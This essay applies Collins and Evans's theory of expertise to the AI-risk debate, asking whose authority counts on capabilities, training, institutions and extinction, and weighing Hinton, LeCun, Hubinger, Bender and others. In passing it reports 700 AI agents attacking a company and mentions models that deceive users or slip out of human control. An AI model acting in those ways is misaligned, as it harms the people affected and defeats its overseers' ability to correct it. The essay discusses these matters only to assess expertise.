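The dispute over AI risk passes Weinel's test. The belief that people could lose control of AI doesn't contradict established science. Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other all have relevant expertise. Researchers have run experiments on how models behave, including Tice and colleagues' experiments on training text, and still disagree about the danger. A president who calls the danger a hoax is therefore wrong to treat the dispute as counterfeit, and so is anyone who claims that all the doubters are hired to spread doubt.

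The result depends on the date. In 2005 most of the people warning about superintelligence worked outside mainstream AI research and had few experiments to cite. An official using Weinel's criteria would probably have ignored them. That might have been a sensible use of her time, but it wouldn't have shown that they were wrong. Weinel says that a lay person can't use his criteria to decide which side to believe in a genuine controversy.

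### Dividing up the question

"Is AI dangerous?" is too broad a question to have a single core set, but it contains narrower ones that do.

| Question | Who has contributory expertise | Where that expertise runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can models do? | People who build and test them, and specialists in the task, such as mathematicians | Models that don't exist yet |
| Does training control what models aim at? | Researchers who train models and test the results, many of them at AI companies | Systems far more capable than today's |
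| How will institutions respond? | Regulators, safety engineers, company insiders and scholars who study such organizations | Emergencies unlike any they have seen |
| How likely is extinction? | Nobody | From the start |

Building a model doesn't make someone the best judge of what it has achieved. *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, a Turkish translation of Gebru and Bender's article for *MIT Technology Review*, describes how OpenAI's mathematical results at first amazed mathematicians, who later found them less new than they had seemed. Mathematicians are better placed than OpenAI's engineers to judge whether a proof is new, even though the engineers know how their model works.

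Gebru and Bender also report that security specialists blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's negligence more than on models running out of control. Both could have contributed, just as a tiger's escape can involve a careless keeper and a dangerous animal.

Spectators can easily misjudge events like this. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry nuclear fuel, and televised the crash to prove that the flask was safe. The flask survived, but Collins and Evans explain that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and rails might have pierced the flask. Few viewers could have known that these details mattered. People who read that 700 AI agents had attacked a company were in a similar position, whether the headline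 frightened them or they dismissed it.

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that recent reports about AI's destructive power are reasons to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. He may be right, but investigators of a break-in have special authority only about what the agents did and why. Choosing a policy also requires judgements about institutions and future systems.

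Collins and Evans classify sciences as well as experts. They expect specialists to agree eventually about whether genetically modified potatoes damage rats' stomachs, because laboratories can repeat the test, but they don't expect agreement in the foreseeable future about unique historical processes, least of all those that people's own choices affect. AI risk concerns a process of this kind.

But their own example was global warming, and within a few years scientists had largely settled whether people were causing it. Researchers may likewise settle some questions about AI, such as whether a particular kind of training stops models from deceiving their users, long before they agree about the risk of extinction.

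### Hinton and the laboratory staff

On 9 September 2026, Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect.

Few people have more contributory expertise than Hinton in how neural networks learn, so his judgment about what they can do deserves a lot of weight. It deserves less on unreleased models, since he left Google in 2023.

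Hinton's expertise on whether training controls a model's aims is mostly what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, meaning experience in one field that helps someone understand the work in a related one. Their example is the manager of a large physics project who has done a different kind of physics. Hinton can follow the experiments easily, but the people who run them know more about what goes wrong.

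Geoffrey Hinton has less authority on how institutions will respond. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nine years later hospitals were still hiring them. He understood image recognition very well, but radiologists do more than read images, and hospitals are slow to change.

He has no more experience relevant to the chance of extinction than Derbyshire does. He may still have good arguments, and she could have asked him for them.

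Hubinger leads research on the aims of models, so his view on whether current training controls those aims deserves more weight than Hinton's. But his 10% estimate also depends on guesses about future systems and about how governments and companies will behave, and his job gives him much less authority on those questions.

Coxon helped to train models at two companies, so he is a good witness to what his colleagues believe and how their employers behave. He resembles the Cumbrian farmers, who had learned from long dealings with Sellafield when to doubt its statements. But he has no special authority on whether his colleagues' fears will come true.

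LeCun's case is similar. He knows neural networks as well as Hinton does, but his prediction that countermeasures will keep up with dangerous AI is also about institutions and machines that nobody has seen yet.

### Bender's complaint

In September 2026 Emily Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". As Prospect explains, journalists listened with awe to people from the AI industry, whether excited or afraid, and ignored the industry's critics or presented them as mere sceptics. Gebru and Bender add that when specialists later correct a company's claims, the corrections get much less coverage.

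In *AI Hype in Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) also trace hype partly to the prestige of technical expertise. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) thought coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

Collins and Evans's scheme supports much of Bender's complaint. A reporter who treats skill at building neural networks as authority on human extinction makes the mistake that Collins and Evans attribute to the 1950s. Bender wants to hear from people with "many different kinds of expertise", and the question about institutions does need people from outside AI.

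Emily Bender should have to pass the same test. TIME notes that she considers herself a linguist, not an AI researcher. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she explains that people imagine a mind behind any fluent text, and that companies encourage this by designing chatbots to call themselves "I". That is her own subject. In the same interview, she calls talk of all-powerful machines a fiction that companies use to sell products. Being a linguist gives her no special authority on whether such machines are possible or on what executives intend.

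Bender also told TIME that nobody should expect a machine-learning system to learn things that aren't in its training data. People who test models have more authority on this than she does, and GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar puzzles is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of her claim.

Bender's history of the field's name has a similar limit. In her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that the phrase was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and his colleagues, she says, used it in the 1950s to unite varied projects and appeal to a funder. This may well be true, but the programs would do the same things under a different name.

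### Testing the scholars of science

STS scholars can claim the most authority on how institutions respond, because many of them have studied regulators, companies and accidents. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that governments will neglect the technology they already have if they build rules around a "future fantasy". His experience is a reason to take the warning about neglect seriously, but it doesn't show that the danger is a fantasy.

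Scholars who describe the culture of AI researchers need to have spent time with them. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, attribute alarm about AI to an industry subculture that believes it is building "a machine god". Hanna, a sociologist, has some inside experience of the industry because she used to work at Google.

By contrast, some scholars who study AGI as an imaginary base their work on reading a few essays or manifestos. Collins holds that people acquire interactional expertise through long contact with specialists, and that reading alone can't replace that contact. These scholars may understand the rhetoric well and still be unable to tell a good safety experiment from a bad one.

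Collins has himself argued about AI for decades. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that computers were far from understanding language as people do, because people learn it by living in a society. He thought people deferring to stupid computers was a greater danger than clever computers taking over.

After ChatGPT appeared, he conceded in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that machines had become startlingly better at handling language. He still thought they lacked an important part of a child's upbringing, which is learning right from wrong while learning to speak. A language model learns from the internet first, and its developers try to teach it morals afterwards. He suggested this is why models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, but allowed that future models might get something closer to an upbringing.

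Collins studies how people learn language and morals, but whether machines need to learn in the same way is a question about training. The evidence so far is limited. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, models behaved better if they were trained from the beginning on text about well-behaved AI. This fits the idea that early learning matters, though learning from text about good conduct is not the same as growing up among people.

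Collins argues that a sociologist can learn to talk like a physicist without doing any physics. Awkwardly for him, this suggests that a model that has read what physicists write might be able to do the same. He thinks, however, that specialists pass on much of what they know in conversation and leave it out of their papers. Physicists could test the model with his own method, by trying to tell its answers from a colleague's.

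### Where experience runs out

Most people can dismiss some claims without understanding the science. Collins and Evans point out that newspaper readers rejected cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy in a jar at room temperature, because they had heard that scientists no longer took it seriously. The readers were right to follow the mainstream, even though one of the scientists who claimed to have discovered cold fusion knew far more physics than they did. But this shortcut works only when specialists have reached a consensus, and there is no consensus on the chance that AI will cause extinction.

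Specialists can sometimes answer a question about an event that nobody has experienced. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Their expertise covered every important step of the argument. They had measured nuclear reactions and knew how hot gas loses energy, and they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, so any fire would go out.

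Nobody has connected what researchers know about AI to the chance of extinction in this way. An argument for a high or a low chance may begin with an experiment on a real model, and the person who ran it deserves a lot of trust on that step. Later steps usually concern machines nobody has built, and what companies and armies would do with them. At each step, a listener can ask who has done anything similar before. If nobody has, she has to judge the argument herself, and shouldn't defer to Hinton because of his Nobel Prize or to Bender because of her knowledge of linguistics.

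People don't need expertise to have a say in how much risk is acceptable. The Cumbrian farmers had a right to be heard because the sheep were theirs, regardless of what they knew about them. If AI could kill everyone, everyone has a similar right to be heard.
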